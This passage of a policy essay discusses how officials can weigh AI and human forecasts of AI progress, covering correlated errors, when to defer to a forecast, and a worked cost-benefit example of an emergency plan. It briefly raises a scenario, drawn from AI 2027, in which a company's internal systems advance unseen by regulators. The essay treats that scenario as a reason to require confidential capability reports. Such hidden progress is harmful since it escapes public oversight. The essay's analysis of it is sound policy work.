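*The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that both AI and human superforecasters have kept underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems that year. A test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year before the post was published found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Nobody has tested them properly on long-range questions. Asking a system to assume fast AI progress also doesn't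 work well, because the system raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what the assumption implies.

An AI forecaster could eventually answer all 1,024 versions of the question about the safety law, and at least one company has tried something similar. The institute is testing causal forecasts with a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Results from a game may not carry over to a real law.

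Alexander's reaction shows how hard it is to decide when to defer. He asked two AI systems for the chance that the United States and China would agree to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. His movement had put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that AI forecasters weren't reliable on this kind of question. He may be right, but he noticed that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views. An official can avoid this by deciding, before seeing a system's answers, which kinds of question to trust it on. A forecast of 1% also wouldn't show that the effort was wasted, since even a small chance of a very valuable treaty can be worth pursuing.

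Worries about experts' conflicts of interest and lack of independence also apply to AI forecasters. Many of these forecasters run on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI, and the official would be asking them about those companies' future. If several departments consult systems built on the same model, agreement between their forecasts is weak evidence that the forecasts are right. Some developers combine models from different companies to make the errors less alike.

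Market prices may also become less independent of AI forecasts. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a founder of Preseen who expects AI to dominate prediction markets soon. If AI forecasters rely on prices that other AI forecasters have set, an official who checks an AI forecast against a market price may be counting the same opinion twice. This already matters to governments, since the British government has used Mantic, another AI forecasting company.

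Even with very accurate forecasts, the official would still have to decide how to use them. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, suggests that this may now be harder than producing the forecasts.

### One decision, changed three times

Suppose a $1 billion emergency plan would prevent $10 billion of the $100 billion loss from a sudden acceleration of AI research. The plan is worth its cost if the chance of the acceleration is above 10%. The official has seen only the superforecasters' 8% forecast from METR's pilot and has therefore turned the plan down. Apart from the pilot's forecasts, the numbers in this example are invented.

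The first change comes from pooling the 8% with the 20% given by the experts in the pilot. The geometric pool is about 13%, so the plan now has an expected benefit of $1.3 billion, $300 million more than it costs. The official doesn't need to know exactly how much weight the experts deserve, because the pool stays above the break-even point of 10% as long as they get at least a quarter of the weight.

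Next, a panel of engineers and security specialists looks at how the plan would work. They report that training inspectors would take two years and cost $100 million, while the other $900 million would go to renting computing power, which the government could do within weeks. The official decides to train the inspectors now and rent the computers only if a publicly released AI completes software projects that take several weeks. If this trigger has a 25% chance of occurring, the expected cost falls to $100 million + 0.25 × $900 million, or $325 million.

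Then the official tests the plan by writing a one-page scenario based on AI 2027, in which the leading company uses its best systems internally before the public sees them. The trigger could therefore come after the acceleration had begun, when renting computers would no longer help. If that happened half the time, the plan would lose half its benefit. The official adds a $20 million scheme that requires companies to report confidentially what their internal systems can do, and bases the trigger on those reports.

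| Plan | Expected cost | Expected benefit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy everything now | $1,000 million | $1,300 million | $300 million |
| Wait for the trigger, assuming it comes in time | $325 million | $1,300 million | $975 million |
| Wait for the trigger, if it comes too late half the time | $325 million | $650 million | $325 million |
| Wait for a trigger based on confidential reports | $345 million | $1,300 million | $955 million |

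The official has deferred to the forecasters for the 13% and to the panel for the two years, and has taken the idea of hidden progress from AI 2027. The official can revise any of these without starting again.

The scenario also raises a new question for the forecasters, which is how likely a trigger based on public models is to come too late if the acceleration happens. The reporting scheme is worth its $20 million if that probability is above about 1.5%.
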